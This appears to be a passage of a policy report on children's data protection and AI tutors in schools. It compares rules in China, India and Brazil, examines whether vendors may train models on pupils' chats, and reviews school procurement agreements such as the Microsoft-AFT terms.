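Teachers face firmer limits than older pupils. They may not use AI as a substitute for teaching or to answer pupils' questions directly, and they may not enter personal information or exam questions into AI tools. They should also avoid using AI-generated content directly to evaluate pupils. *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (Zou, 2025) summed up the policy as using AI to complement human teaching, not replace it. A teacher who looks at the pupil's work could still use Version B's report as an aid, much as Oklahoma's law allows, but should not copy its mark into the gradebook.

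Other parts of the guide are hard to reconcile with these limits. It recommends "digital teachers" that answer questions in areas short of staff. It also encourages "AI study partners" that report on a pupil's knowledge, ways of thinking and cognitive development, which requires data about the pupil. It suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant about anxiety, under adult supervision, but tells them not to enter personal information. The ministry may mean that approved school systems can hold pupils' data while general chatbots cannot, but it does not say so.

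The suggestion about anxiety also conflicts with England's standards on personal matters and distress, though it may help a boarder who has nobody to talk to at night.

The guide sets no penalties, so its effect depends on local education departments. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a binding national law, classes all personal information about a child under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's or guardian's consent to its use. Since January 2024, organisations that handle minors' data have also had to audit their compliance every year. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the main enforcer.

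The same regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for chatbots that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. A company would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and would have to provide a mode for minors with time limits and reminders that the chatbot is not a person. The rules should not apply to a plain fractions tutor, but they might apply to a tutor that has a name and a life story and tells a child it missed her over the weekend.

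### India's exemption for schools

India sets the highest age of consent of the four countries. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a company needs verifiable consent from a parent before it uses the data of anyone under 18. A 17-year-old who wants to practise French on an app therefore needs a parent's permission, whereas in the United States COPPA requires it only for children under 13. Under the draft rules, companies would check this consent with government identification or digital tokens linked to services such as DigiLocker, the state's online document store, according to Financial Express' *DPDP Draft Rules* (2025).

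The Act also bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertisements at them. Without an exception, the ban on tracking would rule out most AI tutors, because they track each child's progress.

The rules the government published in November 2025 include an exemption. An educational institution may track and monitor children without a parent's consent if it does so for its own educational activities or for the safety of enrolled children, according to DPDP Wiki's *Fourth Schedule*. An Indian school could therefore use version A to follow a pupil's progress in fractions. The exemption does not cover targeted advertising.

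The exemption is broader than a guide published by Chambers, a legal directory, suggests. The guide describes it as covering tracking "required strictly" for educational activities, but the word "required" does not appear in the rule. Hospitals and clinics, listed in the same schedule, may process data only "to the extent necessary" to protect the child's health, while the entry for schools has no such limit. A school could argue that version C's filming is behavioural monitoring for an educational activity. Parents could reply that the Act separately bans processing likely to harm a child's well-being, but they would then have to show the harm.

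It is also unclear how far companies can rely on the exemption. A tutoring company that acts only on a school's instructions can reasonably claim that the school is doing the tracking. A company that sells test preparation directly to families would have to argue that it is itself an educational institution. Devprakash (2025), in *Children's Data*, asks whether the schedule's exemptions as a whole are excessive or "structurally risky". For schools, adding the words "to the extent necessary" would remove much of the risk without stopping teachers from using adaptive tutors.

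None of these duties applies yet. The rules on children start 18 months after publication, in May 2027, according to the text on DPDP Wiki. The Data Protection Board, which will enforce them, has existed since the government published the rules (Mondaq's *Operationalising India's Data Protection Regime*). Once the duties start, the board will be able to impose fines of up to 2 billion rupees for breaking those that protect children. Neither the Act nor the rules require AI teaching software to be approved.

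### Brazil's law on children online

Brazil's *Estatuto Digital da Criança e do Adolescente* (ECA Digital) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 17 March 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Brazil's Digital ECA* (2025) explains that the law applies to any digital product aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, even if the company is abroad. Version A is covered because its maker designed it for children. A foreign start-up with a few Brazilian pupils cannot count on being exempt, as many small businesses would be under Australia's draft code.

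The duties under Brazil's ECA Digital cover data protection, parental supervision, advertising and content, and they depend on the risk a product poses to minors, according to Mayer Brown's *Enforcement of Brazil’s ECA Digital introduces new obligations for companies* (2026). A fractions tutor with no advertisements and no messaging between pupils should therefore face lighter duties than a social network. The law also bans using profiling or emotional analysis to target advertisements at children. This would stop version C's maker from selling data on a child's moods to advertisers, but not from using it to choose her next exercise.

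Companies must give parents tools to supervise and control what their children do online. These tools make sense for games but can interfere with schoolwork. If a parent can switch off an AI tutor at seven in the evening, the child may be unable to finish her homework. The school and its supplier will need to agree which settings parents control and which the teacher controls.

Brazil relies less on consent than India does. Its general data protection law asks for a parent's consent for children under 12, but in 2023 the data protection agency, ANPD, accepted that organisations may use other legal bases if the child's best interests come first. Furtado and Terada's *Brazil reshapes children's data protection under the 'Digital ECA' framework* presents the new Digital ECA as part of the same shift from consent to best interests and risk. This suits schools, where consent is hard to refuse,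 but it leaves the company or school to judge what is best for the child unless a regulator checks.

ANPD enforces the Digital ECA and takes complaints through a dedicated online system, according to ANPD's *Eca Digital*. The government issued a detailed decree and restructured the agency the day after the law took effect (Baker McKenzie's *Brazil regulates the Children and Adolescents Online Safety Act (Digital ECA)*). Fines can reach 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil.

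### Brazil's AI bill

ECA Digital does not classify AI tutors by what they do in class, but a separate AI bill would. The Senate approved the bill, which sets different rules for different levels of risk, on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). Its high-risk uses include deciding admissions, assessing pupils' academic progress and monitoring students. Version B would probably be high-risk, as it is in the EU. Version A might be too if following a pupil's progress counts as monitoring, so the bill could cover more everyday practice software than the European Commission's draft guidelines do.

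At an October 2025 hearing in Brazil's lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, a presentation argued that classifying educational AI as high-risk would raise costs, lead small and medium-sized municipalities to avoid AI, and give large organisations more power. The pupils who missed out would be those whose schools already had the least. This objection is serious because municipalities run many of Brazil's primary schools, but it supports defining the high-risk category narrowly, not excluding education from it. A municipality that cannot afford to check whether software grades pupils fairly should be wary of letting it influence their grades.

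The Senate sent the bill to the lower house in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). A year later CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, asked for enough time to study the revised text before the final vote. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported that the bill was still pending in late May 2026, alongside a government bill to create a national system of AI regulators.

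### The four countries compared

| Country | Who consents to the use of a child's data? | Does AI used in teaching need approval, or face limits? | Who enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A parent or guardian for under-14s, where consent is the legal basis | No approval, but AI software cannot be an official textbook, and AI that assesses pupils can be high-impact | The Personal Information Protection Commission for data, the science ministry for AI |
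| China | A parent or guardian for under-14s | Local whitelists of tools, and no independent use of open-ended generation in primary school | Local education departments for the school guide, the Cyberspace Administration for data |
| India | A parent for under-18s from May 2027, except when schools track pupils for education or safety | No approval under the data protection law | The Data Protection Board |
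| Brazil | A parent for under-12s, unless another legal basis serves the child's best interests | No approval under ECA Digital, though the AI bill would make some education uses high-risk | ANPD |

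## May pupils' data be used to train AI models?

A vendor that wants to train its own commercial models on pupils' identifiable chats, as in version D of the example tutor, can rarely do so lawfully. American federal law and the GDPR both limit the vendor to the purpose for which the school shared the data. California went further on 10 September 2026 with AB 1159, which bans companies serving schools from such training. All these laws are more lenient about data that no longer identify anyone, so whether a vendor may train on a child's chat depends largely on whether the chat can ever be made unidentifiable.

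### What "improving the service" can mean

Companies often say in their privacy policies that they use data to improve their services. That phrase can cover five activities with very different consequences for a child.

| Use | What the company does with an 11-year-old's chats | What remains if it later deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| Updating her profile | Revises its estimate of what she knows, to choose her next exercise | The estimate, which it can delete too |
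| Safety logging | Keeps chats so that staff can review harmful replies or signs of risk | Any reports that staff wrote |
| Evaluation | Runs a new version of the tutor on her old questions and checks the replies | Test scores |
| Fine-tuning the tutor | Trains an existing model further on her chats, so that it gives better hints | Changes to the tutor's model |
| Training a general model | Adds her chats to the large body of text from which a model learns language | Changes to a model that may serve customers far outside schools |

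A company that keeps pupils' chats for safety reviews can easily start using them to train AI models too. A school should therefore ask for a contract that lists each use the school allows.

### Why removing names may not be enough

Software can strip names and email addresses from chats, but the remaining details can together identify a pupil. Suppose that in a year group of 120 pupils, one in ten swims for the local club and one in thirty lives on a certain street. If those facts are unrelated, the expected number of pupils who fit both is 120 × 1/10 × 1/30, or 0.4. A child who mentions both is probably the only one who fits, and a classmate could name her.

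Filters also miss nicknames and misspelt names. If the vendor replaces each name with a code so that it can still link one pupil's chats, the details in those chats accumulate over the year. A stricter filter would help, but it would also delete useful material, such as a child's explanation of quarters that describes how she shares a pizza with her brother.

### How a model can memorise a chat

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. It mostly learns general patterns, such as how an explanation of fractions usually goes. But the model can't work out the name of a child's street from general patterns, so it can predict it correctly only by storing it in some form.

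The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes personal data used in training as "absorbed" in the model's parameters, from which someone may be able to extract it. In a 2021 experiment that the opinion cites, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and larger versions of the model memorised more. Companies now train their models to refuse requests for personal details, but this doesn't remove the memorised text. Fine-tuning can add to the risk, because a company may run the same few thousand chats through the model several times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

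An attacker may also be able to tell that a child's data was in the training set without recovering any of it. If the company trained the model only on data from pupils with dyslexia, the attacker would then know that the child has dyslexia.

### Why data are hard to remove after training

A company can delete a chat from a database by removing its entry, but a trained model has no separate entry for each chat, because each one slightly changed many parameters that thousands of other chats also changed. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the chat, which is affordable for a small model but extremely expensive for a large general one. Researchers have developed shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that they remove the information rather than just stop the model from repeating it in response to ordinary questions.

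Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored AB 1159, argues in *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) that a company cannot remove pupils' data from a model after training on it. This is nearly true of general models but too strong for some fine-tuned ones. Companies often store the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file, which they can delete before starting again from the original model.

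### Version D under American federal law

If the pupil is under 13 and version D's vendor passes her chats to its model company for training, COPPA requires separate parental consent, because the FTC does not consider that disclosure integral to the service.

The position is less clear if the vendor trains its own models and doesn't disclose pupils' data to anyone else. A school can authorise only educational uses on a parent's behalf, which rules out building a product for other customers. Fine-tuning the tutor that the class already uses is harder to classify. The FTC's abandoned 2024 proposal would have let schools authorise "improving" the specific service they had chosen, as long as the use was directly related to that service. Without that rule, a careful vendor would ask parents for consent.

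FERPA applies to pupils of all ages and has no rules specific to AI. Whether pupils' data may be used for training depends on whether this fits the purpose for which the school shared the records. Updating a pupil's profile plainly fits if the school bought the tutor to teach her maths, but training a general model does not. Adding "product development" to the contract would not change this, because the school official exception covers work that the school would otherwise give its own employees, and schools do not employ people to build commercial language models.

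Fine-tuning a model for the school's own pupils is easier to justify as part of the service, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the school directly control the records. If the school tells the vendor to delete a pupil's chats, the vendor may be unable to remove the chats' effect on the model.

FERPA does not restrict properly de-identified data. The Senate Committee on Education's staff analysis, *AB 1159* (2026), notes that under federal guidance, schools should take an active part in judging whether data meet that standard. Few schools could check a year of chats for clues to a child's identity, so most would have to trust the vendor.

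### Version D under the GDPR

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Teaching a child fractions and developing software to sell elsewhere are different purposes. Whether they are compatible depends on factors such as the link between them, the child's relationship with the organisation, the sensitivity of the data and the likely consequences. The link is weak because the child had to use the tutor for classwork and would not expect her mistakes to be used to develop a product. The EDPB's opinion does not address compatibility, so vendors cannot cite it as general permission to reuse data.

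A vendor that trains models on pupils' data for its own purposes is no longer just a processor, so it needs its own legal basis. The school also needs a legal basis for sharing the data for that purpose. In the Google case, the Danish regulator held that municipalities had no such basis for letting Google use pupils' data to develop its products.

A vendor's strongest legal basis is probably legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but the vendor must also show that it needs these particular data, that no less intrusive method would work and that the pupils' interests do not outweigh its own. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, replacing names with codes and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset both help the vendor's case. An opt-out is less effective in a school, where many families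 will never read the notice.

The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on data sets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. If an organisation cannot separate the two when it collects them, the strict rules for sensitive data apply to the whole set. So if one pupil mentions her epilepsy in a chat, the vendor could need an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent, before it trains on any of the class's chats.

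### California's AB 1159

California's AB 1159 amends SOPIPA, the state's 2014 law on school software, and its counterpart for preschools. The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), forbids a company to knowingly use pupils' identifiable information to train generative AI or "develop an artificial intelligence system". California's definition of training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, so the ban covers much more than building general models. The Act also adds a chapter that applies the same ban to college students' information from 1 July 2027. It gives no start date for the school and preschool bans, so they should take effect on 1 January 2027, as California laws ordinarily would.

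**Companies covered.** SOPIPA used to cover only products used "primarily" for school that a company had both designed and marketed for schools. It now covers any product that a company knows is used for school and either designed or marketed for that purpose. *Tech companies are selling kids’ data* (Echelman, 2026) names Canvas and Duolingo among the companies that will face stricter rules. The Act also covers companies working on an operator's behalf, which probably includes the company that supplies an AI tutor's model, if it knows that schools use the product. The Act does not cover schools, or general-audience services that were neither designed nor marketed for them.

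**Exceptions.** SOPIPA's exception for adaptive learning remains. A company may also use de-identified data to improve its educational products or advertise their effectiveness, but it must first let the school review its de-identification method. The school may decline, but if it does conduct a review, the company may not use the data until the school finds the method sufficient. Los Angeles Unified, the state's largest school district, raised concerns about the definition of de-identified data at a June hearing (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026), and lawmakers strengthened the schools' role in August.

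Under another exception, the Act's prohibitions do not prevent a company from using information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service. Version D's vendor could argue that fine-tuning its tutor on pupils' chats improves the service. But on that reading the ban would stop very little, since almost any company can describe its training as product development.

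The bill's history mostly supports a strict reading. An early version allowed training that served school purposes and benefited the school, but lawmakers deleted those words in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1159* (2026) proposed clarifying that companies could train generative AI only on de-identified data. However, several Senate analyses, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026), still described the deleted exception as part of the bill, and a vendor could quote them in court. Until a court or the attorney general settles the question, vendors would be wise to fine-tune only on de-identified data.

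**Other limits and lawsuits.** Companies may not knowingly collect or keep information about a pupil's immigration status, sexual orientation, gender identity, or sexual or reproductive health. This rule is awkward for chatbot companies because pupils can type such information unprompted. If a violation causes actual damage, families may sue the company for at least $500 per violation, after giving it 60 days to fix the violation. A parent may struggle to prove that training a model on a child's homework caused such damage.

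### What the opponents said

In the final votes, the bill passed the Senate 32 to 0 and the Assembly 70 to 4. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it. They objected to the lawsuits and argued that limits on sharing data would make it harder for students to find scholarships. On AI, they argued that companies need data to improve teaching tools, assessments and accessibility features. The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, told the Assembly that the ban would "effectively bar" Californian students from educational tools with AI features.

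The College Board's claim is hard to believe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that companies could still train on de-identified data. The bill's sponsor added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google already promise not to train on students' data in their education products, which have AI features.

The industry's broader argument is partly right, but a ban on training does not stop a tutor from adapting to the pupil using it, and many improvements need no training on identifiable chats. For example, if 40% of pupils get an exercise wrong, whoever wrote it can revise it. A company can also test hints on invented conversations, or pay families to take part in a study outside school.

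The ban does more harm where the useful part of the data is hard to separate from a child's identity. Improving an AI tutor that misunderstands children who stammer requires recordings of such children, and a voice can identify the speaker. The Act has no exception for consent, so a parent cannot choose to contribute her son's school recordings. England's product standards and Australia's draft privacy code, by contrast, would both allow some training with a parent's permission. California's approach avoids pressuring families to consent, but a narrow exception for accessibility research, with consent and a school's oversight, would have addressed the opponents' best point.

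The ban on testing could also make products less safe. A vendor that switches to a new language model should check how the model handles real pupils' questions, including messages from children in distress. The exception for "diagnosing" the vendor's service might allow this, but the law is unclear.

The ban also treats school tutors and consumer chatbots differently. If a 15-year-old asks a school tutor about fractions, the company may not train on her identifiable question, but AB 1159 does not apply if she asks a consumer chatbot at home. Makers of general chatbots can therefore train on teenagers' homework in a way that specialist tutoring companies cannot.

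### Orders to destroy a model

If a company has already trained a model on unlawfully collected chats, it keeps much of the benefit even after deleting them. The FTC has therefore required companies to destroy the models as well. In 2022 it settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected information from children as young as eight without valid parental consent. The company had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million. The Edmodo order has a similar term on algorithms.

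These orders do not require anyone to show that the model memorised a child's data. The European approach depends more on what the model contains. The EDPB says that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then demonstrates that it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier violation should not affect its later use. The regulator can still act against the company for the unlawful training. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of the data among the regulator's options. The EDPB's opinion also allows an order to erase the model where that is proportionate.

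The American rule is a better deterrent, because a company cannot keep a valuable product by proving that it no longer reveals anyone's name. But regulators may hesitate to use it against the largest models. Destroying a small tutoring model fine-tuned on pupils' chats is plainly proportionate, but it would be much harder to justify destroying a general model with hundreds of millions of users when pupils' chats made up a tiny part of its training data. A regulator might then settle for a fine, and the chats would remain part of the model.

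If personal data remain in an AI model, the EDPB expects an organisation that uses it to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. A European school buying an AI tutor should at least ask where the training data came from and whether any court or regulator has found a violation.

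## How do school purchasing rules decide which products are used?

A school district can refuse to buy a legal AI tutor, and its contract can forbid practices the law allows, such as training models on de-identified chats. These powers are only useful if somebody in the district reads the documents, asks questions and checks again when the product changes. Few districts have the staff to do this for every product, so many rely on standard contracts, and some buyers negotiate together.

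### From a teacher's request to renewal

Suppose a teacher asks her district for version A of the example tutor, which only gives practice feedback. The district should first find out what she wants it for and whether the district already pays for something similar. If she later uses the tutor's estimates for grades, the original review no longer covers how she uses it.

In the privacy review, staff check whether the tutor collects more data than fractions practice needs and ask which other companies will receive the data. The security review relies mostly on outside evidence, such as SOC 2 Type II reports and penetration tests. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor tests whether a company's safeguards worked over a period of months. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the system. Neither review tests whether children learn fractions from the tutor.

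The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) has a 25-step checklist that includes practical steps as well as paperwork. The academy, a teacher training body set up by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), commits to testing a product's deletion and export tools before launch, setting the product up by age and grade, and training teachers. Testing deletion before any child has an account takes little effort and could reveal that the "delete" button only hides a chat.

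The district then signs a contract. It should repeat part of the review at each renewal, because by then version A may run on a different language model or send questions to a company the district doesn't know. A district that renews without checking will not find out about these changes.

### The National Data Privacy Agreement

American schools and companies long struggled to write privacy agreements that suited both sides, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches*. In 2020 the Student Data Privacy Consortium, whose members include schools, state agencies and companies, released a national model agreement. Districts and vendors have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's standard agreements since 2016, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*. The current version, 2.2, dates from November 2025,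 but the consortium still lists first-version forms for several states, including Arizona and Tennessee.

Williams, in *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, sets out version 2.2, which he wrote with members of the consortium. It makes the vendor a school official under the district's direct control, as FERPA's exception requires. These are its main clauses, with a weak point in each:

| Clause | What the vendor must do | What a district should watch for |
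|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use student data only for the listed services or as the district instructs | "Learning platform" allows far more than "fractions practice" |
| Subcontractors | Hold them to terms at least as strict as its own, with no sale of data | The clause does not make the vendor name the model company or ask before replacing it |
| Retention | Follow its own schedule, if it has one, while the agreement is active | The district sees the schedule only if it asks |
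| Deletion | Delete data within 60 days of a written request or of termination | If the contract merely lapses, the vendor may keep the data until its own schedule or the district tells it to delete them |
| Audit | Assess its security every year and after a breach, and show the district the report on request | The vendor may do the assessment itself and redact the report |
| Breach notice | Tell the district within 72 hours of confirming a breach | A vendor that takes three weeks to confirm its suspicions has missed no deadline |

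Some state forms are stricter. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction requires vendors to get the school's written consent before passing on identifiable student records. Version A's vendor would need that consent before sending a child's identifiable question to its model company. State law in New York and Illinois also requires some contract terms.

The national agreement covers information that the vendor infers, such as a 79% mastery estimate for a child, which COPPA probably does not protect. It also treats all student data as education records, so the district and its vendor don't have to argue over who "maintains" the chats, although a contract cannot determine how a court interprets FERPA.

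The vendor must fill out a long form by ticking each kind of data it collects. The form has boxes for bus card numbers and blog entries but none for chatbot conversations. A careful district would have version A's vendor write "chat transcripts" under "other".

### AI features added after signature

EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard* shows that the agreement has no clause on AI or model training. The purpose clause should stop version D's vendor from training its own commercial models on identifiable chats. But another clause lets a vendor use de-identified data to develop and improve its educational products, even after the contract ends.

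A district that wants to ban this training has to add a term. Unless a law requires the ban, the district should use the version of the agreement that lets it modify the standard clauses with the vendor's consent. The Access 4 Learning Community's *NDPA v2* limits the supplement for state requirements to terms mandated by specific laws or regulations.

A vendor can also add "new or enhanced capabilities" to the agreement by sending the district an addendum. If the district doesn't object in writing within 30 days, the addendum becomes part of the contract. The same rule applies to new kinds of data. For example, a company that sells a practice program without a chatbot could send an addendum on 20 June adding one. If the person named in the contract is on holiday until August, the 30 days will pass before anyone reads the addendum, and the district will have accepted the chatbot.

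The rule has a sensible purpose, since a company with 500 customers could hardly wait for 500 signatures before each update. But a chatbot that lets children type freely should get a new review. A better clause would allow routine updates after 30 days and require written approval for features that generate text, create profiles or collect new kinds of data.

### What Los Angeles missed about AllHere

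In June 2023 the Los Angeles school board approved a contract worth up to $6 million over five years with AllHere, a start-up known mainly for text messages that encouraged school attendance. AllHere was to build "Ed", a chatbot that would answer families' questions and use the district's records to guide each pupil. The district launched Ed in March 2024. Three months later AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave and the district, which had paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off. The company went bankrupt that summer.

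In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that she reported about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when the company had earned about $11,000, and falsely claimed school districts as customers. The charges concern statements to investors and do not show what Los Angeles was told. But a buyer can ask for audited accounts and call the customers a vendor lists, and both checks would have been worthwhile before giving a young company such a large project.

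A former senior engineer at AllHere told the news site The 74 that the chatbot put pupils' personal details into prompts that did not need them and sent requests to servers abroad, against the district's rules. If he was right, the district had suitable rules but had not checked whether the software followed them. A technician could have checked before launch by recording what data the system sent out when a test pupil asked a question.

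The standard agreement would have helped only a little. A yearly security report might have arrived after the company failed. The agreement binds any buyer of the company to its terms, but the vendor can wait until 60 days after the sale closes to tell the district. A right to damages is worth little against a bankrupt company. A district protects itself better by paying in stages, as the vendor delivers working parts, and by regularly getting copies of its data.

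### The terms that Microsoft accepted

On 7 September 2026, Microsoft signed a 31-page agreement with the AFT's academy that covers several things the National Data Privacy Agreement leaves out.

Microsoft may not use pupils' or teachers' data to train, fine-tune or benchmark AI models, even after removing names. It may use the data to improve tools that detect dangers such as self-harm or grooming, but only as far as that purpose requires. This is clearer than California's AB 1159 on the same point.

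A second, less obvious exception covers "telemetry", de-identified technical data about how people use a product. Microsoft may use telemetry for "product improvements" but not to train generative models or profile pupils. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, warns that such data can sometimes still identify people.

Microsoft must also publish a list of its subcontractors, and a district that objects to a new one may cancel the affected product without penalty. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when Microsoft reasonably suspects one. Microsoft must notify the district of significant new features and let it switch them off, so missing an email in June does less harm. Companion chatbots that encourage emotional attachment are banned. Microsoft needs the district's written approval to collect biometric data, including by tracking a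 pupil's gaze or inferring emotions, but it obtained an exemption for two public-speaking tools.

The union's terms on data deletion are weaker than those in the older national agreement. They give Microsoft up to 180 days to remove data from its active systems, compared with 60 days for any vendor under the older agreement. A district that already has the shorter deadline can keep it, because the union's terms cannot reduce a district's existing protections.

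Some of the strictest wording does not bind Microsoft. For example, the academy promises to teach the ban on grading without human review, so a teacher who copies version B's marks straight into the gradebook would be ignoring her training, but Microsoft would not have broken any commitment.

### Whom the terms bind and who can enforce them

The terms cover generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education, and only for customers in the United States. They exclude general office software, search and cloud services, even when schools use them. They would not cover version A, because its maker has not signed. If that maker bought its language model through Microsoft, the terms would not cover the cloud service either.

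Districts have to ask for Microsoft's AI privacy protections for students. According to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the standards would apply to every school with a Microsoft contract from 1 November. The signed text is narrower, since a district can enforce the terms only once they are part of its own agreement. K-12 Dive reported that a district can add them without renegotiating the rest of the contract. By early December, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest, a Microsoft executive told Keierleber.

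A district that has adopted the terms can end the contract if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it. The district can also seek damages, but only those available under its contract or the law, so a cap on liability in the original licence might still apply. Parents get no right to sue under the terms.

The academy can also enforce its own agreement. Its main sanction is to remove Microsoft from the scheme and announce the removal publicly. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* tells families that companies must fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended", but under the signed agreement, the academy may not remove a company merely because it hasn't finished fixing a violation, as long as it is working diligently to do so. In urgent cases, such as banned training, the academy or a district can go to court immediately.

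The academy also depends on money from the companies it is meant to police. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft is giving the union $12.5 million over five years for the project, OpenAI $10 million in money and technical help, and Anthropic $500,000. The terms are demanding despite this funding, but publicly expelling the largest donor would be uncomfortable. Districts do not have this conflict of interest, which is another reason for them to adopt the terms themselves.

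Microsoft can leave the scheme on 60 days' notice, and the terms last two years unless both sides renew them. The ban on training with data already collected continues indefinitely.

### The critics, and the call for a law

Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, welcomed the limits on data but objected that the agreement bound only one company and relied on schools to enforce it, which they could not do. According to *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026), he wants industry-wide standards that state attorneys general and families can enforce in court. He also thinks the agreement avoids the question of whether pupils should use AI at school at all. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against classroom AI, called the standards "a giant nothingburger".

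The first objection is weaker now. Anthropic signed on 10 November, and its terms apply to its existing agreements with districts (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). But as of September, Google, the largest supplier of school technology in the country, had not said whether it would offer similar protections. The objection about enforcement still stands, because a district would have to notice a breach inside Microsoft's systems, prove it, and be willing to cancel software that its schools use every day.

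The two people who signed the September agreement, one of them AFT president Randi Weingarten, also want legislation. On 3 December 2026 they called for privacy rules for classroom AI in *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too* (Weingarten and Smith, 2026), warning that "the window of opportunity is closing". Microsoft has a commercial reason to support such rules, because they would impose on its rivals the costs it has already accepted. That interest is not a reason to reject a law, but legislators should not simply copy a text that Microsoft helped to negotiate. They could start by covering general-purpose products that pupils use at school.

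### How Dutch schools negotiated together

Dutch education bodies, including the IT cooperatives SURF and SIVON, have obtained changes from Google and Microsoft by jointly assessing the companies' products. SURF serves universities, colleges and research institutions, and SIVON serves primary and secondary schools.

Two Dutch universities commissioned an impact assessment of Google's classroom software, which found high risks to privacy, partly because Google decided for itself how to use much of the data about people's activity. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using the software before the new school year unless the problems were solved. That July, Google agreed with SURF and SIVON to act as a processor for this data and to use it for fewer purposes. From August 2023, it offered Dutch schools a version of its Chromebook operating system in which it was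 also a processor. Danish municipalities had no such arrangement for that system at the time.

SURF later assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. In December 2024 it found four high risks and advised institutions not to use the product. Microsoft made changes, and in September 2025 SURF lowered its rating to two medium risks. It still urged caution, because Copilot could give inaccurate information about people and Microsoft kept some data about its use for a long time.

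These negotiations succeeded because of conditions that a single school could not reproduce. The assessors had the skill to examine the data the software sent, so they did not depend on the supplier's description. They also represented a whole national market, and in Google's case a regulator had effectively set a deadline. Each school must still use the recommended settings.

### The EU's model clauses for buying AI

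Data agreements contain little about whether an AI system works. The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI address this. A group of public buyers and specialists updated them in March 2025 with the European Commission's support, and they are voluntary for public bodies. The full version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for the rest.

The full version turns the AI Act's main requirements into promises by the supplier to the buyer. These promises cover risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. The supplier must also help the buyer explain decisions to the people affected and allow audits, and the contract must state who may use which data. Price, liability and the data processing terms required by the GDPR belong elsewhere in the contract.

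The clauses could be valuable to a school buying version B, whose report informs grades. The Act's duties for such systems begin only in December 2027, but a school can ask for the same duties in a contract today. The contract can also specify what the Act leaves open. For example, it could require the software's mark to fall within five points of an experienced teacher's for 95% of test pupils. The supplier may refuse or raise its price, and the school still needs someone who can check the result.

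### Free tools, small districts and the cost of compliance

Purchasing rules do not cover free tools. Anthropic, for example, offers verified teachers a free plan, Claude for Teachers. The company states that it does not train its models on their chats and that the plan includes a data processing agreement, which is better than the terms of many consumer products. But according to Sparks, the company clarified in August 2026 that a teacher who uploads pupils' work without her district's approval might still violate FERPA. A teacher can open an account in a few minutes, while approval may take weeks. Districts could reduce the temptation to skip approval by approving a few tools quickly and telling teachers which ones.

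Small districts have little bargaining power even over products they pay for. The national agreement helps because a vendor that signs its "general offer" lets other districts adopt the same terms without negotiating. A district with 400 pupils can get the privacy terms that a much larger one obtained, though not necessarily the same price. A small district also may not know that a vendor has broken its promises elsewhere. Education Week reported in October 2025 on a congressional bill that would create a federal list of education technology companies that violate student privacy. Australia's shared product assessments address the same problem before a school buys.

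Large districts can also fail to get the terms they want. Keierleber reports that Google said districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, was among those in dispute with the company, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A district can refuse such terms only if it can manage without the product, which is hard when its laptops, email and lessons all depend on one supplier.

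Strict requirements can also make that dependence worse by driving out small competitors. The union's standard requires several security and management certificates, yearly penetration tests and an independent study of how the products perform for different groups of pupils. If the certificates and tests cost $60,000 a year, a company with 20,000 pupils would pay $3 per pupil, while a company with two million would pay 3 cents. Even Microsoft does not yet have the certificate for managing AI, and has until the end of 2027 to get it.

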